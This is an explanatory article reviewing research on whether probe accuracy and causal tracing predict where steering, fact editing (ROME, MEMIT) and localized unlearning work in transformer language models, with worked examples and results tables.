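# Whether Probes and Causal Tracing Show Where to Intervene in Language Models

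## What does it mean for a probe or a causal trace to predict where an intervention will work?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Nearly all current ones use a design called the transformer, which has dozens of layers with many smaller parts in each. Researchers who want to change what a model does, for example to correct a fact or make its answers more truthful, can modify the network's internals directly instead of retraining it. They have to choose where to intervene, because a change that works in one part may do nothing in another. They usually choose by localization, which is any procedure for identifying the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour or a piece of knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes localization as a standard first step before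 many kinds of intervention. Whether localization finds the right place to intervene has to be tested by experiment, and the answer depends on how "right" is defined.

### The parts of a transformer

The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through the layers one after another. Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information between token positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give to the positions before it and brings over a weighted mixture of information from them. The MLP handles every position separately. It multiplies the vector by one weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

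Each layer's attention heads and MLP add their outputs to the vector they receive, so a running sum, called the residual stream, builds up at every token position. If h is the residual stream entering a layer, the attention heads turn it into h′ = h + Attention(h), and the layer passes on h′ + MLP(h′). (Real models also rescale the vectors.) Whatever layer 5 added is therefore still in the stream at layer 20 unless a later layer has cancelled it, so a probe can read a property at a layer that had no part in computing it.

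### Probes and causal tracing

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers that the model's parts produce while it runs. Training the probe does not change the model. A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation vector by a learned weight, adds up the products, and converts the total into a probability that some property is present.

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained one probe for each attention head of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, and rearranged it into 5,918 question-answer pairs, each with a true or false answer. They ran the model on each pair, recorded every head's activation at the last token, and fitted the probes on four fifths of the pairs. Each head's score was its probe's accuracy on the remaining fifth. Many heads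 scored no better than chance, and the best reached 83.3%.

A probe's accuracy needs a baseline. Random guessing gives 50%, but the questions have on average 3.2 true answers and 4.1 false ones, so a probe that always chose "false" would be right about 56% of the time. AUROC, the probability that a positive example outscores a negative one, avoids this problem because its chance level is 0.5 however unbalanced the classes are. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses it for this kind of score. Another check is to train the same probe on random labels. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review, explains that a probe that also does well on random labels may owe its accuracy to memorization, in which case its score reveals little about the model.

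Work on earlier language models had already distinguished information that a probe can decode from information that the model uses. One test, amnesic probing, removes the decodable information from the activations and checks whether the model gets worse at its task. Belinkov reports that removing information a probe could decode accurately did not necessarily cause a large drop in performance.

Causal tracing goes further than a probe because it interferes with the computation. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced it with prompts such as one that asks for the city where the Space Needle stands. They run the model three times:

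1. In the clean run the model sees the ordinary prompt and answers "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run they keep the noise but put back one activation from the clean run, at one token and one layer, and let the model finish.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back. If "Seattle" had a probability of 90% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 50% after the restoration, the tracing effect at that site would be one half.

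### Weight edits and steering

One of the two kinds of intervention is a weight edit, which permanently changes the model's parameters. Meng and colleagues chose the middle layers based on their causal traces and rewrote the second matrix of a single MLP there to make the model, for instance, place the Space Needle in Paris. Every later prompt passes through the altered matrix, including prompts about other landmarks.

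Steering adds a vector v to a model's activations while it runs, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. The parameters don't change, so the model behaves as before once researchers stop adding the vector. A common choice for v is the mean difference, which is the average activation on examples with the property minus the average on examples without it. Researchers can add the vector at a layer of the residual stream or at a few attention heads. Li and colleagues ranked the heads by probe accuracy and shifted the outputs of only the top few.

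Both kinds of intervention have side effects, which make sites harder to compare because a stronger intervention usually increases both the intended effect and the side effects. Sadeghi and Becker measure how far steering shifts the model's predictions on neutral sentences, and they compare steering vectors only when that shift is equal.

Using a probe or a causal trace to choose where to intervene assumes that the place to change a model is where the information can be read, or where restoring an activation brings the answer back. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) remark in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* that people who steer rarely state this assumption and almost never test it. The assumption is appealing because it would reduce the number of runs needed. In the experiments in *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a full search over 22 layers and five strengths takes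 110 steered runs for each behaviour. A score that picked the layer in advance would cut that to five.

### Four meanings of "predicts"

Many studies support a localization by intervening at the identified site and observing that the behaviour changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) object in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that this does not show whether success grows with the strength of the localization, whether the site was necessary, or whether it was the best one available. If an edit works at almost every layer, it will also work at the layer with the largest tracing effect, but it would have worked at a randomly chosen layer too.

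At a minimum, localization should identify sites where an intervention works better than it does at random sites. A random-site control tests this by applying the same intervention at the same number of randomly chosen sites. Many steering studies instead add a random vector at the chosen layer, which tests the vector but not the choice of layer. Random sites are also easy to beat. If steering does nothing in the first and last few layers, any rule that picks layers near the middle will do better than random choice.

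A stronger claim is that intervention success rises with the localization score across all sites. If so, the score is good for discarding weak candidates, but it may still be poor at separating the two or three strongest, which are the ones that matter to someone intervening at a single layer.

Someone who intervenes only at the top-scoring site relies on that site being the best one. It can be the best even when the score ranks all the other sites in the wrong order. But if the score swaps the best two sites, this person will choose the wrong one, even if the rest of the ranking is correct.

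All of these claims can be true on average and false in a particular case. For example, half of a set of facts might trace most strongly to layer 5 but respond best to an edit at layer 15, while the other half do the reverse. Averaged over all the facts, the tracing and editing curves would both peak at layers 5 and 15 and seem to match perfectly, even though the trace points to the wrong layer for every fact. Hase and colleagues compared tracing with editing fact by fact because, they note, Meng and colleagues had compared them as averages over facts.

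The same gap appears in steering. Hundia and colleagues found that they could pick good layers for a behaviour as a whole by measuring how well the training examples separate along the steering vector. However, an individual example's position along that vector did not consistently predict whether steering would succeed on it when the model wrote free text. *Where to Steer* (2026) describes a predictor that chooses a layer for each prompt instead of using one fixed layer per behaviour.

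### Three measures of agreement

In an invented example that puts numbers on these claims, two models have five layers each, and a probe reaches the same accuracy at each layer in both. A layer's steering effect is the percentage-point gain in the target behaviour from steering at that layer alone.

| Layer | Probe accuracy, both models | Steering effect, model A | Steering effect, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
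| 1 | 60% | 0 | 36 |
| 2 | 70% | 1 | 40 |
| 3 | 80% | 2 | 37 |
| 4 | 85% | 40 | 35 |
| 5 | 90% | 4 | 38 |

Rank correlation measures how closely the ranking of layers by probe accuracy matches their ranking by steering effect. It is +1 when the rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The usual version, Spearman's ρ, is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a layer's two ranks and n is the number of layers. In model A, the rankings differ only in that layers 4 and 5 are swapped, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.90. In model B, Σd² is 20 and ρ is 0.

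The distance between peaks is the number of layers between the site with the best score and the site with the largest effect. In model A, the best score is at layer 5 and the largest effect is at layer 4, so the distance is one layer. In model B, they are at layers 5 and 2, so the distance is three layers.

The share of the best effect kept is the effect of steering at the layer the probe picks, here layer 5, divided by the effect of steering at the best layer. It is 4 of 40 points (10%) in model A and 38 of 40 (95%) in model B.

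The probe does much better in model A by rank correlation and by distance, yet steering at the layer it picks there loses nine tenths of the effect. In model B, the probe's ranking of layers is useless, but steering at its chosen layer loses almost none of the effect because steering works about equally well at every layer. A random layer would have done nearly as well, so the share of the effect kept should be reported with a random-site control.

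In real models too, a score can correlate well with steering effects across layers and still pick a poor layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) scored the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, by applying the model's own output matrix to each layer and counting how often the right answer ranked first. For geography questions, the rank correlation between this score and the steering effect was 0.76, but the top-scoring layer was three layers away from the best one, and steering there produced only 0.1% of the effect at the best layer. For word transformations, such as naming the opposite of "hot", the top-scoring layer was one layer away and produced 99.7% of the best effect. The loss can also differ between tasks when the distance is the same. A variant of the score with a learned correction missed the best layer by three layers on both analogies and sequences,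 but steering at the chosen layer produced 8% of the best effect on one task and 47% on the other.

A study's conclusion can depend on which measure it uses. Wang and colleagues decided in advance to count reading and steering as dissociated if their peaks were at least five layers apart, or if the correlation across layers (of the values themselves, not their ranks) was below 0.30. In the first model they tested, the peaks were seven or nine layers apart, depending on the steering strength, and the correlation was 0.45 or 0.36, so the result met only the first criterion. The two kinds of measure can also agree. For speech models, *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) reports one setting with a rank correlation of about zero and peaks at layers 9 and 23, and another with a correlation of 0.64 and peaks at layers 13 and 12.

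For choosing a single site, the share kept is the most useful of the three measures because it shows how much of the best available gain remains when the score picks the site. But it is mostly noise when even the best site does very little. Hundia and colleagues compute it by dividing the gain over the unsteered model at the selected layer by the gain at the best layer. In their test of steering Gemma-2-9B on hallucination, accuracy was 32% without steering, 72% at the top-scoring layer and 96% at the best layer, so the share kept was 40/64, or about 63%. For sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding figures were 86%, 82% and 88%, which gives a share of minus 200%. With 50 test questions, this means the best layer gained one correct answer and the selected layer lost two.

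Which site works best also depends on the strength of the intervention. Hundia and colleagues used the best of five strengths for each layer, whereas Wang and colleagues compared layers with the strength set to a fixed fraction of the activation's size. A layer that needs a strong intervention can look useless at a fixed strength and good at a tuned one, even though its probe accuracy is the same.

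## Does causal tracing show which layer to edit to change a fact?

Causal tracing is the standard way to choose the layer for a fact edit, as Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) note in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*. Its results, averaged over many facts, point to a region of the model where edits work well. But it is nearly useless for choosing the layer for a single fact, because the strength of the trace at a layer barely predicts how well an edit there will work.

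### Tracing a single fact

Hase and colleagues trace the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. In the restored run they put back only MLP outputs, at one token at a time. Written as a formula, the tracing effect is

(p_restored − p_noised) / (p_clean − p_noised).

Restoring one MLP usually adds too little to the residual stream to bring the answer back, so researchers restore a window of adjacent layers at once. With a window of five, the score for layer 10 comes from restoring layers 8 to 12. This blurs the result and distorts the scores near the first and last layers. With a window of ten, the score for layer 1 comes from restoring layers 1 to 5, while the score for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10. Layer 5 therefore has an advantage over layer 1 that has nothing to do with where the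 fact is stored. Hase and colleagues found that the peaks moved toward the first and last layers as they shrank the window.

Repeating the restoration for every token and layer produces a grid of effects. Meng and colleagues averaged these grids over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject, at layer 15 alone, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs over a window of layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Restoring the residual stream in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there.

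They hypothesized from these averages that when the model recalls a fact, MLPs in the middle layers add what it has memorized about the subject to the residual stream at the subject's last token. Attention heads in later layers would then copy that information to the end of the prompt.

### How ROME and MEMIT edit a fact

Meng and colleagues tested the hypothesis with an editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory. The input to W is a key k that encodes the subject, and the output v = Wk encodes facts about that subject. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

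1. To find the key k*, they run the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the input to W at the last token.
2. To find the value v*, they use gradient descent to search for an MLP output that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to the way the model continues "Space Needle is a".
3. They replace W with Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. The matrix C summarizes the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces, and Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

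The term added to W is rank one, meaning it is a column multiplied by a row. Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*) = v*, so the new matrix returns the desired value for this key. For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ times the single number (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk. Of all the matrices that turn k* into v*, this one has the smallest squared error on the existing memories.

This algebra doesn't favour any particular layer, and the gradient descent in the second step fits v* to whichever layer the researcher has chosen. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose the layer. To check their choice, they tried ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and they carried over best to reworded prompts at layer 18, three layers from the tracing peak. Meng and colleagues took this as strong agreement with the tracing results. They also conjectured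 that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. If so, average traces can correctly identify the middle layers as the region to edit, but the trace for a single fact cannot show which of those layers to choose.

ROME changes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extends it to thousands of facts with MEMIT, which spreads each change over several layers. Meng and colleagues chose the layers with a variant of causal tracing. For 501 facts that GPT-J (an open model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters) completes correctly, they restored the state at the last subject token twice, once with that token's MLPs working normally and once with them frozen in their noised condition. Freezing the MLPs made the largest difference at layers 3 to 8, so they edited those six layers.

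For each fact, MEMIT first finds the change δ to the residual stream at layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. It then works upward from layer 3, whose matrix supplies a sixth of δ. Layer 4 supplies a fifth of what is still missing, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recomputes the activations after each edit, because changing one layer alters the inputs to all the later ones. Each layer's update is Δ = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹, where the columns of K are the keys of all the new facts and the columns of R are the changes the layer should make to their values. C again stands for the existing keys, this time multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly the method protects old memories.

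After 10,000 edits to GPT-J with MEMIT, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 98.9% of the facts, compared with 50.2% after applying ROME 10,000 times in a row. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues also tried five sets of layers, four in the region with large tracing effects and one near the end of the model. Edits in the late set were considerably worse, which they write confirms the importance of the causal analysis. The result shows that the early and middle layers are a better target than the late ones, but it compares averages, so it cannot show whether tracing identifies the right layer for each fact.

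### The test fact by fact

Hase and colleagues made that comparison using CounterFact, the dataset that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, which pairs each true statement with a false answer for the edit to install. They took a tenth of the dataset and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, so that there was knowledge to locate. They traced each fact with a window of five layers and took the largest effect over all tokens at each layer. They then used ROME to edit the fact separately at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. They number layers from 1, so their layer 6 is evidently layer 5 in Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues' numbering, which is the default for ROME in GPT-J. MEMIT's layers 3 to 8 likewise become 4 to 9.

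Three scores measured success, each scaled so that 1 is ideal:

- The rewrite score is the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise. A rise from 0.02 to 0.90 scores 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.
- The paraphrase score is the same calculation on reworded prompts.
- The neighbourhood score measures side effects. It is 1 if the probability of the new answer stays the same for a similar subject, such as Marseille after an edit about Paris, and 0 if it changes as much as possible.

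For many facts, the causal tracing effect was strongest at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, well outside the range that MEMIT edits. Yet editing layer 6 with ROME reached an average rewrite score of 99%, which suggested a problem with using traces to choose the layer to edit.

Facts with a larger tracing effect at layer 6 were very slightly harder to rewrite there (correlation −0.13). They should have been easier to rewrite if tracing were a guide to editing. The correlation was close to zero at most other layers.

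Hase and colleagues then pooled all the layers and used regression to predict the rewrite score. The choice of edited layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in the score (R² = 0.947), and the tracing effect alone accounted for 1.6%. Together they accounted for 94.8%, so adding the tracing effect improved the prediction by 0.1 percentage points.

### Does a ceiling explain the result?

One objection to these figures is that ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Almost every edit at those layers succeeded, which left hardly any variation for tracing effects to predict.

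The high R² for the choice of layer reflects little more than ROME's failure at layer 28, and it does not mean that layer 6 is much better than layer 13 for rewriting. The layer-only regression had a typical error of 0.073, which together with its R² implies a total variance of about 0.10. If eight of the nine layers score about 0.98 and layer 28 scores about zero, the variance between layers is (1/9)(8/9)(0.98)², or 0.095, which is about 94% of the total.

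The other two scores, which Hase and colleagues report in an appendix, are a fairer test because they are farther from their maximum.

| Score, editing with ROME | R² from edit layer | R² from tracing effect | R² from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 0.947 | 0.016 | 0.948 |
| Paraphrase | 0.279 | 0.001 | 0.303 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| Average of the three | 0.620 | 0.003 | 0.629 |

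The choice of layer leaves 72% of the variation in edit success on paraphrases unexplained, and adding the tracing effect explains only 2.4 percentage points more. That gain is too large to be chance in a sample of this size, but it is of little practical use. The regression also allows the relation between tracing and success to differ by layer and to be positive or negative. When Hase and colleagues plotted the average of the three scores against the tracing effect, the relation was somewhat negative at most layers, so favoring facts with strong tracing effects would have made results slightly worse.

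The neighbourhood score is harder to interpret because even the choice of layer accounts for only about 1% of its variation. Most of the differences in side effects must therefore come from the facts themselves or from noise.

The ceiling therefore explains the size of the 0.947 but not the failure of tracing. It does make that failure matter less in practice. An edit at almost any layer rewrites the fact, so someone who follows the trace will usually succeed on the rewrite score, though not because of the trace. Steering likewise worked at every layer of the invented model B.

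The same pattern held when Hase and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-2 XL, with a window of ten, with effects measured only at the last subject token, and with ZSRE, a dataset of factual questions. It also held when they replaced tracing with a method that sets activations to zero and measures how much of the answer's probability disappears. For the 74 of 652 facts whose tracing effect was concentrated in a few layers, adding the tracing effect raised R² only from 0.927 to 0.929. This counters the objection that traces are so spread out that an edit anywhere will hit part of the stored fact.

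### Making the edit more like the trace

Editing installs a false answer, while causal tracing restores a true one, and this difference might explain the mismatch. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four other editing problems that share more with causal tracing. Their example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". They tested each problem with ROME, with MEMIT spread over five layers, and with constrained fine-tuning, which trains one layer or five adjacent layers while limiting how far each weight can move. The last column of the table gives the largest increase in R² across these methods, in percentage points, from adding the tracing effect as a predictor of the rewrite score.

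| Problem | What the edit should do | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | Make it give the answer it gave when the subject was noised | 1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | Make it answer "Spain" even though the subject is noised | 3.2 |

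When Hase and colleagues tested Fact Erasure with fine-tuning at one layer, the tracing effect barely improved predictions of how well the edit worked. One would most expect location to matter in this task, since removing a fact seems to require finding it first. They used the 489 facts whose true answer had a probability of at least 0.02, so that there was something to erase. The choice of layer alone gave an R² of 0.643, and adding the tracing effect raised it to 0.646. More than a third of the variation remained unexplained, so there was still room for the tracing effect to improve the predictions. The task only requires lowering the probability of one answer to one prompt, which is a weaker goal than making a model unlearn a subject.

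Fact Forcing resembles causal tracing as closely as an edit can, with the same noise in the input and the same goal of restoring the true answer. It has little practical value, but it is the only editing problem where tracing effects were clearly related to edit success. With fine-tuning at five layers, the tracing effect alone gave an R² of 0.10 for edit success. Adding it to the choice of layer raised R² from 0.634 to 0.666, accounting for about 9% of the variation that layer choice left unexplained.

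The noised input appears to explain the difference. Hase and colleagues rule out the target answer as the cause, because Error Injection, Tracing Reversal and Fact Amplification have different targets but gave similar results. They also rule out the direction of the change, because erasing and amplifying a fact gave similar results.

Even so, the gain is small, and with ROME it shrank to 0.3 points. The two procedures still differ in that tracing restores activations the model itself produced for the fact, whereas editing searches for any change to the weights that yields the right output. An edit can succeed at a layer where restoring activations has no effect, and Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute.

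### What tracing got right

These results don't overturn the average findings. Hase and colleagues credit causal tracing with showing that MLPs in the early and middle layers matter at the last token of the subject. ROME does work better at that token than at others. They add that the evidence for this choice of token also consists of averages, and that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger. Both MLPs and attention heads can show large tracing effects, and editing experiments were needed to show that MLPs are the better target. When Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues edited attention in GPT-J instead, the results were considerably worse.

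How well a layer works for editing also depends on which side effects are measured. Editing one fact about a subject can damage the model's general knowledge of that subject. For example, changing an island's location might lead the model to describe it as a university campus. Hase and colleagues measured this damage by checking whether the edited model still assigned high probability to descriptions of the subject it had generated before the edit. By this measure, later layers were generally better to edit, the reverse of the trend for the other scores.

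"Does Localization Inform Editing?" limits its claims to the setting it tested, which was short English prompts about simple relations, two models of up to 6 billion parameters, and a handful of localization and editing methods. It interprets causal tracing as showing where the forward pass carries a fact, which turns out to be a different question from where to change it. It doesn't conclude that causal tracing is wrong about where information is.

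### Newer models

Editing methods from 2026 still use causal tracing to pick layers. *Moir* (2026) traces six models, three of them instruction-tuned, and edits the run of adjacent layers with the largest total effect. In Qwen3, instruction tuning moved the peak effect from layer 8 to layer 14. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) covers editing rules such as scientific formulas. In GPT-J, formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule traced to layers 2 to 4, and specific instances of the rule traced to layers 13 to 15. The method therefore edits different layers for different forms of the rule.

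*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared tracing with editing layer by layer in four newer models. Two of them, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, are masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks in any order instead of writing from left to right. The other two, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, are left-to-right models of similar size. In all four, the average trace peaked at the last subject token in the early to middle layers, mainly in the MLPs, as it had in GPT-2 XL.

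They then moved a four-layer MEMIT edit through the layers of the two diffusion models and compared its success at each position with the tracing effect there. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. Two other localization methods agreed almost perfectly with the traces in Dream (rank correlation 0.98 for each), so poor tracing did not cause the mismatch. The tracing effect faded after the early to middle layers, but edits still worked well at much later ones.

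The 0.98 is compatible with Hase and colleagues' findings. Park and Jo traced one set of facts and edited another, so they could only compare averages, and averages can agree even when tracing fails for every individual fact. The result for Dream shows that even the averages can disagree. Park and Jo chose their layers by trying them all. The best windows were layers 1 to 4 in LLaMA-3, 7 to 10 in Qwen2.5, and 4 to 7 in both LLaDA and Dream. Dream's best window differed from Qwen2.5's even though its training started from Qwen2.5's weights.

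Datta and colleagues tested how well edits work when causal tracing chooses the layer, compared with other ways of choosing it. They used R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME, and chose one layer per model and dataset with each method. The methods included causal tracing, random choice as a control, and their own Layer Gradient Analysis, which picks a layer without making any edits. For each layer, it computes two gradients, which describe how small changes to that layer's weights would affect the model's loss on the old answer and on the new one. It multiplies the two gradients number by number, adds up the products over a sample of proposed edits, and picks the layer with the largest total.

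The table shows the share of the new answer's tokens that the edited model predicted correctly when the question was reworded. The facts come from ZSRE. The random column gives the mean score for three randomly chosen layers, and the last column gives the score for the single layer that turned out to work best.

| Model | Random layers | Causal tracing | Gradient analysis | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
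| GPT-2 XL | 59.2% | 74.7% | 81.5% | 88.4% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 81.2% | 88.6% | 89.9% | 91.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | 76.9% | 70.4% | 88.0% | 92.9% |

Editing the layer chosen by causal tracing clearly worked better than editing random layers in the two older models, but worse in Gemma3. The Gemma3 comparison is shaky because three random layers are a small sample. The gap between the traced layer and the best layer is more informative, and it was 14 points in GPT-2 XL and 23 in Gemma3. However, editing the traced layer in Gemma3 had much smaller side effects, leaving 94% of unrelated answers unchanged, compared with 77% for the layer chosen by gradient analysis.

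Across datasets and editing methods in GPT-2 XL, gradient analysis improved the combined score over tracing by only about 2% on average, and tracing did better in one case. Gradient analysis had a clearer advantage in speed, running 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer. Tracing was meant to replace that exhaustive search but sometimes took about as long.

These results also make it doubtful that a model has a single best layer for editing facts. For ZSRE in Gemma3-12B, the best layer differed across four measures, so a trace with one peak cannot match them all. It was layer 18 for the original question, 40 for reworded questions, 22 for questions that require a further step of reasoning, and 11 for leaving unrelated facts unchanged.

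### Choosing a layer for each fact

Choosing a layer separately for each fact ought to help if facts are stored in different layers, but causal traces are a poor basis for the choice because they change with the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring localization and editing, traced the Eiffel Tower's location with three prompts and got a different layer each time (16, 12 and 20). Two prompts about the Space Needle gave layers 18 and 14. These are only a few examples, but the variation matters because an edit has to work for every wording of a fact.

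A perfect rule for choosing layers might not gain much either. Datta and colleagues edited each fact at every layer, kept the best result, and compared this with the best single layer for the whole dataset. On ZSRE, Counterfact and WikiRecent, a set of facts recently added to the database Wikidata, the gap in rewrite accuracy was never more than 2.4 points in any of the three models. It was larger on WikiBio, where the new answer is a long statement about a person:

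| Rewrite accuracy on WikiBio | GPT-2 XL | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer chosen by tracing | 68.9% | 68.2% |
| Best single layer | 82.6% | 85.4% |
| Best layer for each fact | 89.0% | 93.0% |

Using a better fixed layer removes more than two thirds of the shortfall from tracing. The bottom row is an upper limit, since the best layer for each fact was chosen after seeing the results. The best fixed layer also benefits from hindsight, but much less. When Datta and colleagues chose it on a tenth of each dataset and tested it on the rest, accuracy on WikiBio did not change in either GPT-2 XL or Gemma3.

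Other methods choose which layers to edit for each fact without using causal tracing. *HiEdit* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a selector that picks layers for each edit in Llama-3-8B. In a small sample, the selector favoured layers 20 and 24 for facts about music and layers 14 and 15 for facts about diseases. It did better than randomly chosen layers, especially at preserving unrelated facts and earlier edits, but that comparison doesn't show whether a good fixed set of layers would have done as well. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler rule, editing the layer whose MLP responds most strongly to the fact, along with its two neighbours. This relies on the assumption that a strong response marks a good place to edit, and the same kind of assumption failed for causal tracing.

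*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways to choose which layers to edit in Gemma3, for edits that involve images as well as text. Success on the edit itself was 94.8% when the method always used the last three layers, 95.2% with layers chosen by causal tracing and 96.0% with layers chosen for each input. On a finer-grained test of generalization, the scores were 70.9%, 75.0% and 76.3%, in the same order. On the ordinary test of generalization, choosing layers for each input scored lowest, at 91.1%, compared with 93.1% and 93.3% for the other two methods.

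## Does locating knowledge help to erase it?

Unlearning means training a model to lose chosen knowledge while keeping the rest, for example to remove private data or dangerous information. The forget set contains the knowledge to remove, and the retain set contains examples of what the model should keep. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) defines exact unlearning as training a new model on the retain set alone. This takes too much compute for large models, so practical methods modify the existing model instead. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) describes two independent choices in these methods, the objective that training optimizes and the scope, meaning which weights may change. Localized unlearning limits the scope to weights that seem to hold the unwanted knowledge.

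A common objective is negative preference optimization (NPO). Let r be the current probability of a forget-set answer divided by its probability before unlearning. NPO minimizes −(2/β) log σ(−β log r), where β is a constant and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The push against the answer is proportional to 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ). This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 0.5, it is about 0.18 once the answer has a hundredth of its original probability. Because the push weakens in this way, NPO is more stable than simply pushing the probabilities of forget-set answers down.

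Location could matter more for erasing knowledge than for rewriting a fact. An edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris has worked if the model then answers "Paris", wherever the change was made. Unlearning can produce the right output and still fail, because training may block one route from the knowledge to an answer but leave others open. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) lists studies in which unlearned models still gave the supposedly erased information when researchers rephrased or translated the question. Hase and colleagues' Fact Erasure test, in which tracing barely predicted success, could not detect such failures because it scored a single prompt.

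### Output tracing and fact lookup

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argued that localization can help if it finds the right mechanism. They use the term "output tracing" for methods that score parts of a model by their effect on the final answer, such as causal tracing and a faster approximation, attribution patching. They expected these methods to favour the parts that extract a fact and turn it into an answer. They wanted instead to change the MLPs that look the fact up, which add information about the subject to the residual stream.

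Their main dataset pairs 1,567 athletes with basketball, baseball or football. They trained probes to read each athlete's sport at every layer of three models and chose the MLPs in the layers where probe accuracy rose steeply. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. A steep rise suggests that those layers add the information, whereas the layer with the most accurate probe may only carry it.

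One experiment trained models to forget the sport of every basketball player. Two extra loss terms preserved the other athletes' sports and the ability to predict ordinary text. Output tracing, fact lookup and random choice each selected the same number of weights to train. The table gives the share of basketball players whose sport the model still got right, first on the prompt used in training and then in a multiple-choice format. The last column is accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

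| Parts trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.000 | 0.767 | 0.602 |
| Causal tracing | 0.201 | 0.849 | 0.611 |
| Fact lookup | 0.002 | 0.110 | 0.613 |
| Random parts | 0.952 | 0.822 | 0.612 |
| All MLPs | 0.000 | 0.279 | 0.606 |
| Whole model | 0.000 | 0.196 | 0.595 |

Attribution patching and fact lookup work equally well when tested with the original prompt. But the model trained at the attribution-patching sites still answers more than three quarters of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so its training suppressed the answer to the original prompt while leaving the knowledge available in another format. Whether the choice of site seems to matter therefore depends on how success is measured.

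The bottom two rows weaken the case for fact lookup. Guessing among four sports would score 0.25, and training all the MLPs or the whole model already brought accuracy close to that. The 0.110 from fact lookup is below chance, so missing knowledge alone can't explain it. Because the forget set contained all the basketball players, a model could also do well by never choosing basketball.

A second task avoids this shortcut. Guo and colleagues picked 16 or 64 athletes from all three sports and trained the models to give a wrong sport for each. Only the models edited at the lookup sites also gave the new answers to any real extent on multiple-choice questions. Their accuracy was more than 40 points higher than that of models edited using causal tracing or trained in full.

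Guo and colleagues also ran a relearning attack, in which they retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Knowing one athlete's sport is little help in predicting another's, so any recovery on the second half suggests that the knowledge had survived the edit. The attack recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits based on causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup sites. However, they describe the results of training the whole model, all the MLPs or random parts as competitive with those of fact lookup. In the CounterFact tasks, the attack recovered no more than 7% regardless of which site was edited, which is too little to distinguish between the sites.

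The evidence that output tracing is a poor way to choose where to erase knowledge is therefore stronger than the evidence that the lookup sites are an especially good place to do it. Output tracing did worse than using no localization on both multiple choice and relearning. Fact lookup was clearly better than training the whole model at making new answers carry over to another format, but only slightly better at resisting relearning.

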